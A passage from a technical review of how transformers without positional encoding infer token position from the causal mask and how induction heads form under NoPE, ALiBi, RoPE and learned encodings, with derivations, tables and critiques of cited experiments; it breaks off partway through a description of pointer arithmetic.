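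Haviv and colleagues also tested whether token order matters to the model's predictions. They picked one token in each of 100 WikiText-103 sequences, shuffled the tokens before it, and measured the loss on that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so they conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires.

The experiment shows only that the model's predictions depend on word order, as any useful language model's must. Shuffling leaves the number of predecessors at every position unchanged, so it does not remove the signal that the probe reads. It also seems to have moved the final token of the prefix, from which the model makes its prediction, so even a model that ignored everything except the latest token would do badly on the shuffled text.

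Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens it can attend to at each position, and hence the position itself, but they did not specify how. Later papers proposed three mechanisms: a count based on the start token, the shrinking variance of averages, and the similarity of neighbouring averages.

### Counting from the start token

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, a paper mainly about longer sequences than those seen in training, give explicit weights that compute position in the first layer. Three coordinates of the residual stream are enough:

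1. The embedding of every token has a 1 in the first coordinate. The second coordinate is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others, and the third is empty.
2. One attention head builds its keys from the first coordinate only. All keys are then identical, so every permitted token gets the same score, and at position $i$ each receives a weight of $1/i$.
3. The head's values copy the second coordinate. Only the start token contributes, so the head's output is exactly $1/i$, which it writes to the third coordinate.
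4. The MLP of the same layer converts $1/i$ into $i$.

On the input "start A B C", the head writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the MLP turns these into the absolute positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without the mask, the head would write 1/4 at all four positions.

Later layers can turn absolute positions into relative ones. If a head takes the query $(1, -i)$ at position $i$ and the key $(j, 1)$ at position $j$, their product is

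$$1 \cdot j + (-i) \cdot 1 = -(i - j)$$

At position 5, the tokens at positions 3, 4 and 5 receive −2, −1 and 0. This is ALiBi's penalty with a learnable slope. The MLP can also write other functions of position, such as sines and cosines, which would let later heads use the rotation that works for sinusoidal encodings.

The construction becomes more sensitive to rounding at later positions, because neighbouring values differ by only $1/(i(i+1))$. This gap is 0.009 at position 10 and one millionth at position 1,000. If a model stored the fraction in bfloat16, neighbouring positions would start to round to the same number at about position 180. A trained model with this mechanism would therefore represent position less precisely late in a sequence. Haviv and colleagues observed this, but the other explanations predict it too.

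These are existence proofs, and Kazemnejad and colleagues did not look for the three coordinates in a trained model. They did compare the attention patterns of a NoPE model with those of models that use explicit encodings. All were 12-layer models trained on SCAN, a dataset of short commands and the action sequences they describe. The NoPE model's patterns were closest to those of the model with T5's bias, which has one learned value for each range of lags, and furthest from those of the models with sinusoidal encoding and RoPE.

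The paper infers that NoPE models learn something like a relative encoding in practice. It measures the distance between layers of two models as the smallest distance between any pair of heads, one from each model. With 12 heads per layer, that is 144 pairs, and a single similar pair makes the two layers look alike. The distance also compares only where heads attend, and a model could produce the same pattern by counting from the start token or in some other way.

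### Variance that shrinks with position

The second explanation needs no special weights. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan et al., 2023) studies an untrained transformer with random weights. An average of many independent numbers varies less than an average of a few. If each token's value is +1 or −1 at random, the average over 4 tokens is typically about 0.5 from zero, and the average over 100 tokens about 0.1. Under a causal mask, later tokens average over more values, so their attention outputs are smaller.

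Let $d$ be the model's width and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random weights. Assume the inputs are independent random vectors that layer normalisation has scaled to variance 1.

1. Queries and keys are random and small, so all attention scores are close to zero. With the settings of GPT ($d = 768$, 12 heads, $\sigma = 0.02$), the scores have a variance of 0.0079. The softmax then gives each token a weight close to $1/i$.
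2. Each coordinate of a value vector is a sum of $d$ inputs with random weights, so its variance is $d\sigma^2$. Averaging $i$ independent values divides this by $i$.
3. The output matrix adds up $d$ coordinates in the same way and multiplies the variance by another $d\sigma^2$.

Each coordinate of the attention output $o_i$ therefore has variance

$$\text{Var}(o_i) = \frac{d^2 \sigma^4}{i}$$

The layer adds this output to the token's own embedding, whose variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$ at every position. The GPT settings give these values:

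| Position | Variance of the attention output | Share of the total after adding the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.00094 | 70% |
| 512 | 0.00018 | 32% |

The variance depends on how many tokens came before, so it encodes absolute position, but less distinctly later in the sequence. It halves from position 1 to position 2 but falls by only 0.2% from position 511 to position 512. Chi and colleagues use this to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probes lost accuracy late in the sequence. In a masked language model, every token averages over the whole sequence, so the variance is the same everywhere and doesn't encode position.

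Layer normalisation rescales every vector to the same overall variance before the next layer, but it does not change the proportions in the last column, so the mixture of context and embedding still depends on position. Chi and colleagues prove that the variance of a single coordinate also still changes with position after normalisation, unless the coordinate's fixed random weights happen to make it exactly average.

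The researchers tested the theory on a 12-layer model with frozen random weights. The inputs were random vectors instead of words, so the probes could not exploit regularities of language. On sequences of 512 positions, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128. The probes did better, and they improved with depth. The exact formula depends on near-even attention weights, but the general effect depends on them less, since variance still fell with position when the researchers made the initial weights ten times larger.

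Training could remove these effects, so Chi and colleagues also trained a 12-layer NoPE model on web text for 50,000 steps. The lowest layer's attention weights stayed close to even, and the variance fell with position almost as the theory predicts. Higher layers departed from the theory. The researchers suggest that these layers attend more by meaning than by position, which would also explain why probes do worse near the top of trained models.

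### Neighbouring positions with similar vectors

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) start from the same averages but compare them with one another. The average at position 5 covers tokens 1 to 5, and the average at position 6 covers the same tokens plus one more, so the two should point in similar directions. The average at position 50 contains mostly other tokens, so it should be less similar to both.

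Their derivation treats token vectors as orthogonal unit vectors, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. The dot product of two averages then depends only on the tokens they share. Attention weights sum to 1, so when a later position spreads its attention over more tokens, each shared token tends to get less weight and the dot product falls.

With perfectly even weights, the cosine of the angle between the averages at positions $j$ and $i$ (where $j \le i$) has a simple form. The $j$ shared tokens each contribute $\frac{1}{i} \cdot \frac{1}{j}$, which gives a dot product of $1/i$, and the averages have lengths $1/\sqrt{i}$ and $1/\sqrt{j}$. Dividing the product by the lengths gives

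$$\cos(o_i, o_j) = \sqrt{j / i}$$

For a token at position 6, the similarity is 0.91 to position 5, 0.82 to position 4 and 0.41 to position 1. The nearest earlier token always scores highest, so a head that compared these vectors directly would favour recent tokens, as an ALiBi head does. This relative signal ranks earlier tokens by distance from the current one, but it does not measure lag, since positions 1 and 2 have the same similarity, 0.71, as positions 100 and 200. The similarity at lag 1 also rises from 0.71 at position 2 to 0.995 at position 100, where lag 2 scores almost as high, at 0.990.

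Zuo and colleagues measure the effect in real models with an adjacency score. For each token, they take all pairs of positions up to its own and compute the fraction in which the nearer position has the vector more similar to the token's own. Random vectors score about 0.5 and perfectly ordered vectors score 1. They trained six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters on four tasks that depend on order: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first occurs, and recovering how a sequence had been rearranged.

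The token embeddings scored between 0.47 and 0.58. One layer of causal attention was enough to create the pattern. In untrained models, the score rose to between 0.97 and 0.99 after the first layer and stayed there. In trained models, it averaged 0.89 after the first layer and 0.98 after the second, then declined to 0.82 in the last. Models with ordinary unmasked attention did not show the pattern, even with a learned positional encoding. The pattern also disappeared when the initial weights were ten times larger than usual, because attention was no longer spread evenly.

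Applying the same score to the variance of each vector allows a direct comparison with the account of Chi and colleagues. Across the four tasks, the first layer of the trained models averaged 0.95 for variance, higher than the 0.89 for similarity. The variance score dropped to 0.79 in the second layer and to about 0.61, close to chance, in the last layer. In one model, the final layer reversed the order. This fits the finding of Chi and colleagues that only the lowest layer of their trained model followed the theory.

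Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict position in sequences of 32 digits, using the digits 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing. A probe that received only the similarity between a token's vector and the vector at the last position did best in almost all layers. The mask hides the last position from earlier tokens, so only a query at the last position can compute this similarity, which again makes it a relative signal. In layers 2 to 6 of the trained models, variance predicted position less accurately than the full vector. Neither similarity nor variance predicted position perfectly, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two together probably cannot explain why the models solve order-dependent tasks with up to 100% accuracy.

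### How the three accounts fit together

All three describe the same even average over the permitted tokens. At position $i$, that average contains the start token with weight $1/i$, has a norm of about $1/\sqrt{i}$, and points in nearly the same direction as the averages just before it. The first two properties give absolute position, and the third orders positions by nearness. A model could use any or several of them, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

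Variance and similarity both depend on tokens being different from one another. If a sequence consists of one word repeated, with no start token, every average equals that word's vector, and neither its length nor its direction changes with position. Adding a start token restores the positional signal. Partial repetition also weakens the signal. With only five possible digits, as in the probing experiment of Zuo and colleagues, the average variance cannot fall below about a fifth of its initial value, and it is already close to that floor at position 32. Ordinary text is also partly repetitive, because common words recur. Chi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory.

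The start-token count depends on a particular arrangement of weights that gradient descent would have to find, whereas the variance and similarity signals are present before the first training step in any network whose initial attention is close to even. Variance and similarity therefore better explain why NoPE models start learning at all, while the start-token count is a better candidate for a precise signal that a model could learn during training.

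Researchers have tested two of the three signals, variance and similarity, in trained models. Chi and colleagues checked variance in one small language model trained on web text, and Zuo and colleagues checked both in small models trained on synthetic tasks. Similarity survives training better than variance, which persists mainly in the first layer. The start-token count has been tested only indirectly, through the comparison of attention patterns.

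### Later work on what the mask contributes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the mask produces a bias toward the beginning of the sequence, which grows with depth, rather than imitating an encoding. Each layer after the first attends to outputs that already contain the first token, so that token's share grows. In the three-token example with even attention, the first token makes up 33% of the third position's output after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as layers are added, if the attention weights stay bounded away from zero. Their model leaves out residual connections, which in a real transformer keep reintroducing the current token.

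Wu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on inputs that listed eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with a copy of one item, whose label the network had to give. In the training data, the right answer was always in either the first or the last pair. With sinusoidal encodings or RoPE, the networks learned to favour both ends. With only a causal mask, they learned to favour the first pair but not the last. Wu and colleagues reason that a network that simulated an encoding could have learned to favour any position, and conclude that the mask does not work by simulating one.

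The experiment is informative about small networks, but it is weak evidence against the construction of Kazemnejad and colleagues. That construction needs a start token to count from and an MLP after the first attention layer to turn $1/i$ into a position. The networks in this experiment had neither, and they had only one head per layer. A fair test would add a start token and an MLP, then check whether the network still fails to learn a preference for the end.

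More recent evidence comes from models with a positional encoding. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, asked why RoPE models show traces of absolute position even though their attention scores depend on lag. They fitted each head's attention with a separate value for each lag, then measured how much more of the variation absolute position explained. The extra share was small, averaging 1.2% in a Llama model, and was about the same on random tokens as on natural text.

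They attribute part of the effect to the softmax denominator, which sums over $i$ terms at position $i$. Even if every score depends only on lag, a token at lag 1 therefore gets a larger weight early in the text, as it does in an ALiBi head. To measure the mask's contribution, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from trained models and attributed to it whatever part of the effect disappeared. Over the first five positions, the mask's share was 80% in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral-7B. Beyond the first 25 or so tokens, little absolute-position structure remained from any source.

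This measurement only approximately separates the mask's contribution from other sources, as the paper acknowledges, because removing the mask from a model trained with it also changes all the activations that later layers read. The paper also fits its formula to scores before the softmax. The softmax denominator cannot affect those scores, so either the measurements used attention weights or removing the mask changed the scores in some other way.

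The remaining part comes from the residual stream, and some of it depends on the first token. Under a causal mask, position 1 can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on the first token. If that is always the same start token, the vector is the same in every sequence, and later heads can find it. Replacing the start token's embedding removed 40% of the residual-stream part at early positions. These are RoPE models, but the result makes it plausible that trained networks use the start token as an anchor for position, as Kazemnejad and colleagues assume in their construction.

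### Why a decodable position may go unused

A probe can read positions from the activations of Chi and colleagues' randomly initialized model, even though the model has had no training and performs no task. The positional information comes from the architecture. Finding it in a trained NoPE model therefore does not show that training put it there or that any later computation depends on it.

A probe can also extract more than the model can. The probes in these studies have their own nonlinear layers and are trained on thousands of examples labeled with the correct positions. An attention head computes its query and key using only linear projections. A nonlinear probe can easily compute a signal such as the variance of a vector, which is a sum of squares, but a head can't access that signal directly unless an earlier MLP has converted it.

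A probe that misses by five positions on average does well against a baseline error of 128, but a previous-token head with the same error would attend to the wrong token almost every time. All three accounts also predict that neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart as the sequence grows.

To show that a model uses a position signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as in the blurring experiments on GPT-2 small. Haviv, Chi, Zuo and their colleagues did not run a comparable experiment on a trained NoPE model. Such an experiment would remove the component that encodes the count, the variance or the similarity, leave the words in place, and measure whether attention to the preceding token breaks down.

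## Induction circuits in models without positional encoding

A NoPE model can recover position from the causal mask, but only after the first attention layer. The two-layer induction circuit has its previous-token head in that first layer, where the heads of a NoPE model receive only token identities. In a NoPE model, the circuit therefore has to start later or take a different form.

### Why a first-layer head cannot find the preceding token

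In the first layer of a NoPE model, the attention score depends on the two tokens and on nothing else:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e(t_i)^{\top} M\, e(t_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Let $s(x, y)$ be the score that a query from token $x$ gives to a key from token $y$. If a sequence ends in C and all its tokens are different, the attention weight that C gives to an earlier token $u$ is

$$a(u) = \frac{\exp s(\text{C}, u)}{\sum_{u'} \exp s(\text{C}, u')}$$

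The sum runs over all tokens in the sequence, including C itself. Reordering the earlier tokens changes neither the numerator nor the sum, so each token keeps the same weight regardless of its position.

Suppose that in "A B C" the head at C gives A a weight of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. The preceding token is B, so it gets 0.3. In "B A C" each token gets the same weight as before, but the preceding token is now A, so it gets 0.6. A previous-token head would need a weight near 1 on B in the first sequence and on A in the second. Since the weights on A and B are the same in both sequences and add up to at most 1, the weight on the preceding token averages at most 1/2 over the two orders.

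Adding more heads to the layer does not help, because no head's output at C depends on token order, and the MLP that follows processes each position separately.

The ceiling falls as the sequence grows. With $i - 1$ different earlier tokens, each of them stands at lag 1 in an equal share of the possible orders, so the average weight at lag 1 is

$$\frac{1 - a_{ii}}{i - 1}$$

In a model without positional encoding (NoPE), a first-layer head can give the previous token an average of at most 11% of its attention at position 10 and 1% at position 100. A head that ignores the current token and spreads its attention evenly over the others reaches this limit, so training cannot improve on it. In a repeated-sequence test with blocks of 100 different random tokens, no first-layer NoPE head can average a previous-token score above about 0.03. The first-layer head L0H7 in Gemma-7B, which uses RoPE,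 gives the previous token a weight of 0.999 on random tokens.

Without positional encoding, a first-layer head can still attend to the preceding token when the tokens themselves indicate which one it is. For example, it could learn to attend from "Francisco" to "San", which would raise its previous-token score on ordinary text. This doesn't help an induction circuit, which has to work for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

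*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reaches the same result by splitting a single head's score into a content part and a positional part, $\varphi(i)^{\top} W_p\, \varphi(j)$, where $\varphi(i)$ is the vector that the encoding assigns to position $i$. Without an encoding, $\varphi$ is the same at every position, so the positional part is the same for all pairs of tokens, and no choice of $W_p$ can raise the preceding token's score relative to the others. The bound of one half that Barbero and colleagues proved for NoPE heads relies on a doubled token, whereas the reordering argument needs no repeated tokens and gives a much smaller bound late in a sequence.

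### Building the circuit in three layers

Wang and Sato state in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that a three-layer transformer can implement the induction mechanism without positional encoding. The first layer uses the start-token count of Kazemnejad and colleagues to write each token's position into the residual stream. Layers 2 and 3 then have the same task as in a model with positional encoding. The weights below for these two layers are one way to complete the circuit, and the paper's proof may use others.

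On the input "start A B C A", the circuit computes the following:

| Position | Token | Layer 1 head writes | Layer 1 MLP writes | Layer 2 copies | Match for the query "A" at position 5, in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 1 | start | no |
| 2 | A | 1/2 | 2 | start | no |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 3 | A | yes |
| 4 | C | 1/4 | 4 | B | no |
| 5 | A | 1/5 | 5 | C | no |

Layer 2 contains the previous-token head, and a position number alone is not enough for it. If the queries and keys contain only the position and a constant, the score is a straight line in $j$ for any given query. A straight line is highest at one end of the permitted range, which means the first token or the current one. To put the peak at lag 1, the MLP in layer 1 can also write the square of the position. The head can then use the score

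$$-\beta\,(i - 1 - j)^2 = -\beta\,(i-1)^2 + \beta\,\big(2(i-1)\, j - j^2\big)$$

The term $-\beta (i-1)^2$ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms equal $\beta$ times the dot product of the query $(2(i-1), -1)$ and the key $(j, j^2)$. For a query at position 5, the scores for keys at positions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are $-\beta$, 0, $-\beta$, $-4\beta$ and $-9\beta$. With $\beta = 5.3$, the preceding token receives about 99% of the attention, and the same $\beta$ works at every position.

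The squares become very large in long sequences. At position 1,000, the part of the score that remains peaks at about 5.3 million. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are about 33,000 apart, so rounding would erase a lead of 5.3. In 32-bit precision they are 0.5 apart. An MLP can avoid the problem by writing sines and cosines of the position instead.

Layer 3 is an ordinary induction head. Its query matrix can be the identity, and its key matrix pairs each token with the form in which the previous-token head copies it:

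$$W_K = \sum_{k} e(k)\,\big(W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, e(k)\big)^{\top}$$

This is the matching matrix that Bietti and colleagues use in the second layer of their circuit. With nearly orthogonal embeddings, the attention score is close to 1 where the copied token equals the current token and close to 0 elsewhere. At position 5 the head attends to B, and its output matrix raises the model's score for B as the next token.

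### What repeated tokens do to the circuit

Layer 2 in this construction scores keys by position alone, so doubled words do not affect it. A design that used the straight-line score and suppressed the current token by matching its content would fail on doubled words, as L2H2 in GPT-2 small does.

Repeats do affect layer 3, just as they do in a model with an encoding. If A occurred several times, every token that followed it matches the query. For a two-layer model with a relative encoding and very sharp attention, Wang and Sato show that the part of each token's logit (its score before the final softmax) that comes from the input is proportional to the share of A's earlier occurrences that the token followed. If B followed A three times and D followed it once, B's contribution is three times D's. The formula has an extra term when the sequence begins with A. The first token has no predecessor,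 so the previous-token head copies the token itself, and the induction head finds a false match there. Adding a start token prevents this false match.

The start token also provides all the positional information in layer 1, which makes the construction fragile. If all tokens are identical, including the first, the model cannot recover position at any depth. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that in this case every head in a NoPE transformer spreads its attention evenly and the model gives the same output at every position.

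The other weakness appears when the start token recurs, for example as a separator between documents in one training sequence. With two start tokens among six tokens, the head in layer 1 writes 2/6 instead of 1/6, and the MLP decodes this as position 3 instead of 6. The error does not cancel when the previous-token head compares nearby positions, because after the second start token the decoded position rises by only 1/2 per token. The head's attention therefore peaks at lag 2 instead of lag 1.

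### Whether two layers could be enough

With positional encoding, two attention layers with one head each are enough for an induction circuit, without MLPs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses such a model, and Wang and colleagues' theorem covers one with a linear bias. The NoPE construction needs three attention layers, with an MLP after the first.

The extra layer is a small addition to a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Wang and Sato's proposition shows that three layers are enough, but not that they are necessary. Two layers can do something similar on short inputs, because an average over earlier tokens contains some information about their order.

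In "A B C A", suppose the first layer spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens. The share of A in its output at the four positions is then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A second-layer head can score each position by its share of A and subtract a penalty wherever the token itself is A. The penalty rules out positions 1 and 4, and B scores higher than C because 1/2 is greater than 1/3. The head therefore attends most to B, the token after the earlier A, even though the model has no previous-token head.

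This shortcut deteriorates quickly with length. If B is at position $j$ and A has not occurred again, B's lead over the next token is

$$\frac{1}{j} - \frac{1}{j+1} = \frac{1}{j(j+1)}$$

At position 100 this is about 0.0001, so the head would have to multiply its scores by about 46,000 to get a lead of 4.6, which gives odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Sato's appendix contains the same sequence of scores in a proof about a model with a relative encoding whose first layer is untrained and so attends evenly. They conclude that the second layer then attends almost evenly over the whole sequence. A trained NoPE model could still use a weak version of this shortcut, in which case its attention would decline slowly over the tokens after the match instead of forming a single peak.

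### Scaling the position vectors of GPT-2 small

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) compared induction heads in models with and without positional encoding. They trained five versions of GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 for 4,000 iterations. Each version multiplied its learned position vectors by a fixed factor before adding them to the token embeddings. A factor of 1 gives the standard model, and 0 gives a NoPE model.

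The last column below compares the average induction score with that of a head that spreads its attention evenly over all permitted tokens.

| Factor | Perplexity | Heads counted as induction heads | Average induction score | Multiple of an even head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 6 | 0.0010 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 19.8 | 25 | 0.0006 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 20 | 0.0024 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 19.7 | 15 | 0.0038 | 5.5 |
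| 2 | 19.8 | 13 | 0.0055 | 7.9 |

Perplexity barely changes, but as the factor increases from 0.5, the average induction score rises and the number of heads falls.

To count induction heads, Mistry and colleagues put the dataset's 500 most frequent tokens in random order, repeated the sequence once, and recorded the attention from each token in the second copy to the first copy. They averaged the results over ten random orders and compared 21 positions in the first copy, from ten tokens before the current token's earlier occurrence to ten tokens after it. A head counted as an induction head if its average attention was highest at the token right after the earlier occurrence.

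This criterion has no minimum height, so a head with an almost flat curve passes if its tiny maximum falls in the right place. If the maximum were equally likely to fall on any of the 21 places, about 7 of the model's 144 heads would pass by chance, and the NoPE model has 6. The standard model had 4 before any training, with an average induction score of 0.0007. By this measure, the NoPE model's number of induction heads is consistent with chance, while the trained standard model's 20 is clearly above it.

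Part of the reason why the scores are so small is how the paper defines them. It adds up the attention weights that go to correct induction targets and divides by all the attention in the sequence. The first copy has no correct targets but accounts for half of the total, so a perfect induction head would score 0.5 on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A head with even attention scores

$$\frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i=501}^{1000} \frac{1}{i} \approx 0.0007$$

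which is exactly the value reported for the untrained model. The induction score described earlier, which averages only over the second copy, would be twice as high for the same head.

Even so, the best average in the table is only about 1% of the maximum. The averages include every head that passed the criterion, even weak ones, and many heads gave much of their attention to the most recent tokens or to the start of the prompt. The amount of training data also matters. Mistry and colleagues trained a GPT-2 small with the standard encoding on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and it reached an average of 0.05 over 39 heads. They did not report a NoPE model trained on that dataset.

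The version with a factor of 0.5 has the most induction heads by the paper's count, 25, but their average score is slightly below the score that evenly spread attention would give. The number of heads is therefore a poor measure of how strong induction is in any of these models.

Attention also declines more slowly over the tokens after the match in the NoPE heads. The time constant (the distance over which the fitted curve falls to 37%) is 29.1 tokens, compared with 3.1 in the standard model. The shortcut through averages would produce such a slow decline, but so could fitting a curve to noise. A long time constant is also not by itself evidence of a missing encoding, because the version with a factor of 2, which had the highest induction scores, has a time constant of 34.1 tokens.

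All five versions started from the same initial weights, and the paper mentions no runs with other random seeds. Small differences, such as 15 heads against 13, may therefore be due to chance. The gap between the NoPE model and the standard one is larger, but it also comes from a single run of each.

The results suggest that a NoPE model of this size, trained on about 117 million tokens, forms much weaker induction heads than a model with position vectors, but it may still be able to continue a repeated pattern. Mistry and colleagues also gave their models a list of random tokens followed by a repeat of one token from the middle of the list, and measured which token the models predicted next. Models with the standard encoding strongly tended to predict the token that had followed the repeated token's first appearance, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers removed the heads with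 induction scores above 0.01. The paper does not report this test for the NoPE model, so it is unclear whether that model copied in some other way or hardly copied at all.

The equal perplexities do not settle this either. Perplexity averages over all tokens of ordinary text, and only some of them continue a pattern that occurred earlier, so a model could lose most of its ability to copy rare sequences and compensate with better predictions on other tokens. Measuring the loss on the second copy of a block of random tokens would test copying directly.

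### Previous-token heads in trained NoPE models

No published work seems to measure previous-token heads in a trained NoPE model. Mistry and colleagues recorded attention only from the second copy of a block to the first, and their formula covers only tokens more than 250 positions back, which excludes the preceding token. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns using the most similar pair of heads in a layer, but those heads need not attend to the preceding token.

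*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) comes closer, but for a different architecture. It studies models that combine layers in which each token sees only a fixed window of recent tokens with global layers that have no encoding. A window gives a cleaner signal of distance than the full causal mask. If two tokens lie $d$ positions apart and each averages evenly over its last $w$ tokens, with $d$ smaller than $w$, the averages share $w - d$ tokens. For orthogonal token vectors, the cosine of the angle between them is

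$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

This similarity depends only on the distance between the tokens, whereas under the full mask it also depends on their positions in the sequence. With a window of 128 tokens, the similarity is 0.992 at lag 1 and 0.984 at lag 2, so a head that used it to find the preceding token would have to amplify a very small difference and suppress the current token, where the similarity is 1. The paper plots how the scores in the global layers vary with distance, including on random tokens, but it averages them over the heads of a layer, which could hide a single sharp previous-token head.

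## Finding an earlier occurrence at any distance

An induction head has to find a token by its content, and the matching token may be 10 or 10,000 positions back. The positional encoding can change the attention score of that match and the scores of the tokens competing with it.

### Competing tokens without an encoding

A NoPE model has no distance penalty, so a match at lag 10,000 gets the same score as a match at lag 10. Long contexts are still harder, wherever the match is, because the softmax divides attention among more tokens. If the correct token's score exceeds every other token's score by a lead of 10, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 69% among 10,000 and 18% among 100,000. Each tenfold increase in context adds about 2.3 to the lead needed for a given attention weight. In real text, partial matches score above zero and raise the required lead further.

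A NoPE model could indirectly favour distant matches. The positional signals from the causal mask are sharpest near the start of the sequence, so a previous-token head should copy most cleanly there. For a given query, the matches furthest back would then have the most precise keys. This follows from accounts of how the mask reveals position, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

### ALiBi's penalty on distant matches

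ALiBi subtracts slope × lag from the score of a match. It also penalises distant competitors, so their total weight stops growing with the context. At slope $\mu$, all competing tokens together count for at most $1/(1 - e^{-\mu})$ tokens at lag 0, or about 256 at slope 1/256. A match therefore receives 99% of the attention if its content score has a lead of

$$m = \mu \cdot \text{lag} + \ln\frac{99}{1 - e^{-\mu}}$$

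The table applies this to six of the slopes in an eight-head model.

| Slope | Penalty at lag 10 | Penalty at lag 1,000 | Penalty at lag 10,000 | Lead needed at lag 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 500 | 5,000 | 506 |
| 1/8 | 1.3 | 125 | 1,250 | 132 |
| 1/32 | 0.3 | 31 | 313 | 39 |
| 1/64 | 0.2 | 16 | 156 | 24 |
| 1/128 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 78 | 17 |
| 1/256 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 39 | 14 |

At lag 10, any of the eight heads can serve as an induction head, and each needs a lead of between 8 and 10.5. At lag 1,000, only the two or three flattest heads can. At lag 10,000, even the flattest head needs a lead of about 49. For comparison, Gemma-7B's previous-token head gave the preceding token scores of about 14 to 35. Adding heads supplies more slopes close to 1/256 but doesn't extend the range, because the smallest slope under the standard rule is always 1/256.

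The penalty helps with nearby matches because it lowers the scores of competing tokens. In a 10,000-token context, the flattest ALiBi head needs a smaller lead than a NoPE head for matches up to about 940 tokens back, and a larger lead for matches farther back.

The flat heads are also the ones that Schallon found attending mostly to the first token in BLOOM models. An induction head typically attends to the start token when it has no match, so some of these heads could be induction heads, but attention to the first token isn't enough to tell which.

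### Slow and fast rotations in RoPE

With RoPE, an induction head works best if the query and the matching key point the same way before rotation. The score of a match is then the cosine sum with every phase set to zero:

$$s(\text{lag}) = \sum_r A_r \cos(\theta_r \times \text{lag})$$

At a lag of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.0001 radians per token rotates the two vectors 0.1 radians apart, so the cosine is still 0.995. A rate of 0.1 radians per token rotates them 100 radians apart, or almost 16 full turns.

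| Rate | Lag 10 | Lag 1,000 | Lag 1,030 | Lag 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.839 | 0.562 | 0.904 | −0.952 |
| 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.862 | −0.782 | 0.562 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | −0.839 | −0.641 | 0.862 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.515 | −0.839 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.540 |

The value of 0.862 for rate 0.1 at lag 1,000 is high only because the rotation, 100 radians, happens to be close to a whole number of turns. Suppose a head has an amplitude of 10 at both rate 0.0001 and rate 0.1. A match at lag 1,000 scores 18.6, but a match at lag 1,030 scores 2.1. Changing the phases would not help, because a phase that aligns the rate-0.1 vectors at lag 1,000 misaligns them at lag 1,030.

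An induction head can avoid the problem by keeping its queries and keys close to zero in the fast pairs. This fits Barbero and colleagues' finding that the slowest pairs in Gemma-7B have by far the longest vectors.

A head that relies on slow pairs has fewer dimensions for telling tokens apart. On the standard schedule, a head with 128 pairs has 96 that turn by at most 1 radian over 10 tokens, but only 32 that do so over 1,000 tokens and none over 10,000. If the head spreads its match evenly over those 32 slowest pairs, it keeps about 89% of its maximum score at lag 1,000. At lag 10,000 the cosines partly cancel and the score falls to about −19% of its maximum, so the head would attend less to the match than to an unrelated token.

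Raising the constant 10,000 in the frequency formula slows every rotation except the fastest. Llama3-8B-Instruct uses 500,000, and its slowest pair rotates by only about 0.02 radians over 10,000 tokens.

### Interference from position vectors

Learned absolute and sinusoidal encodings do not penalise distance, but any position vectors that the induction head does not filter out add a term to its attention score that is unrelated to the match. The key contains the positions of both the attended token and the token before it, because the previous-token head copies the earlier token's position along with its identity.

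With sinusoidal vectors, this extra score tends to favour recent tokens. In a model of width 768, the dot product of two position vectors at lag 10 is about 68% of its maximum. It falls to about 16% at lag 1,000 and is slightly negative at lag 10,000. A head whose attention scores include a small part of this dot product therefore weakly favours nearby matches.

Trained induction heads seem to filter out position well. In GPT-2 small, averaging a head's keys over about 500 samples of web text removes most of the content and leaves the part that depends on position. Scores calculated from these average keys show how the head would attend based on position alone. With these scores, the induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 spread their attention almost evenly over earlier positions, whereas many heads in layers 2 to 4 attend only to the last few tokens. GPT-2 small has only 1,024 position vectors,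 so it can't be used to test this filtering at longer lags.

### Pointer arithmetic

Position vectors in the residual stream also allow a second induction algorithm. Elhage and colleagues compare them to the addresses of tokens, and the algorithm is known as pointer arithmetic after the programming technique of moving through memory by adding to a stored address. It works in three steps:

1. A duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, finds the earlier occurrence.
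2. Its value contains the position vector of that occurrence, and the head copies this vector into a separate subspace at the current position.
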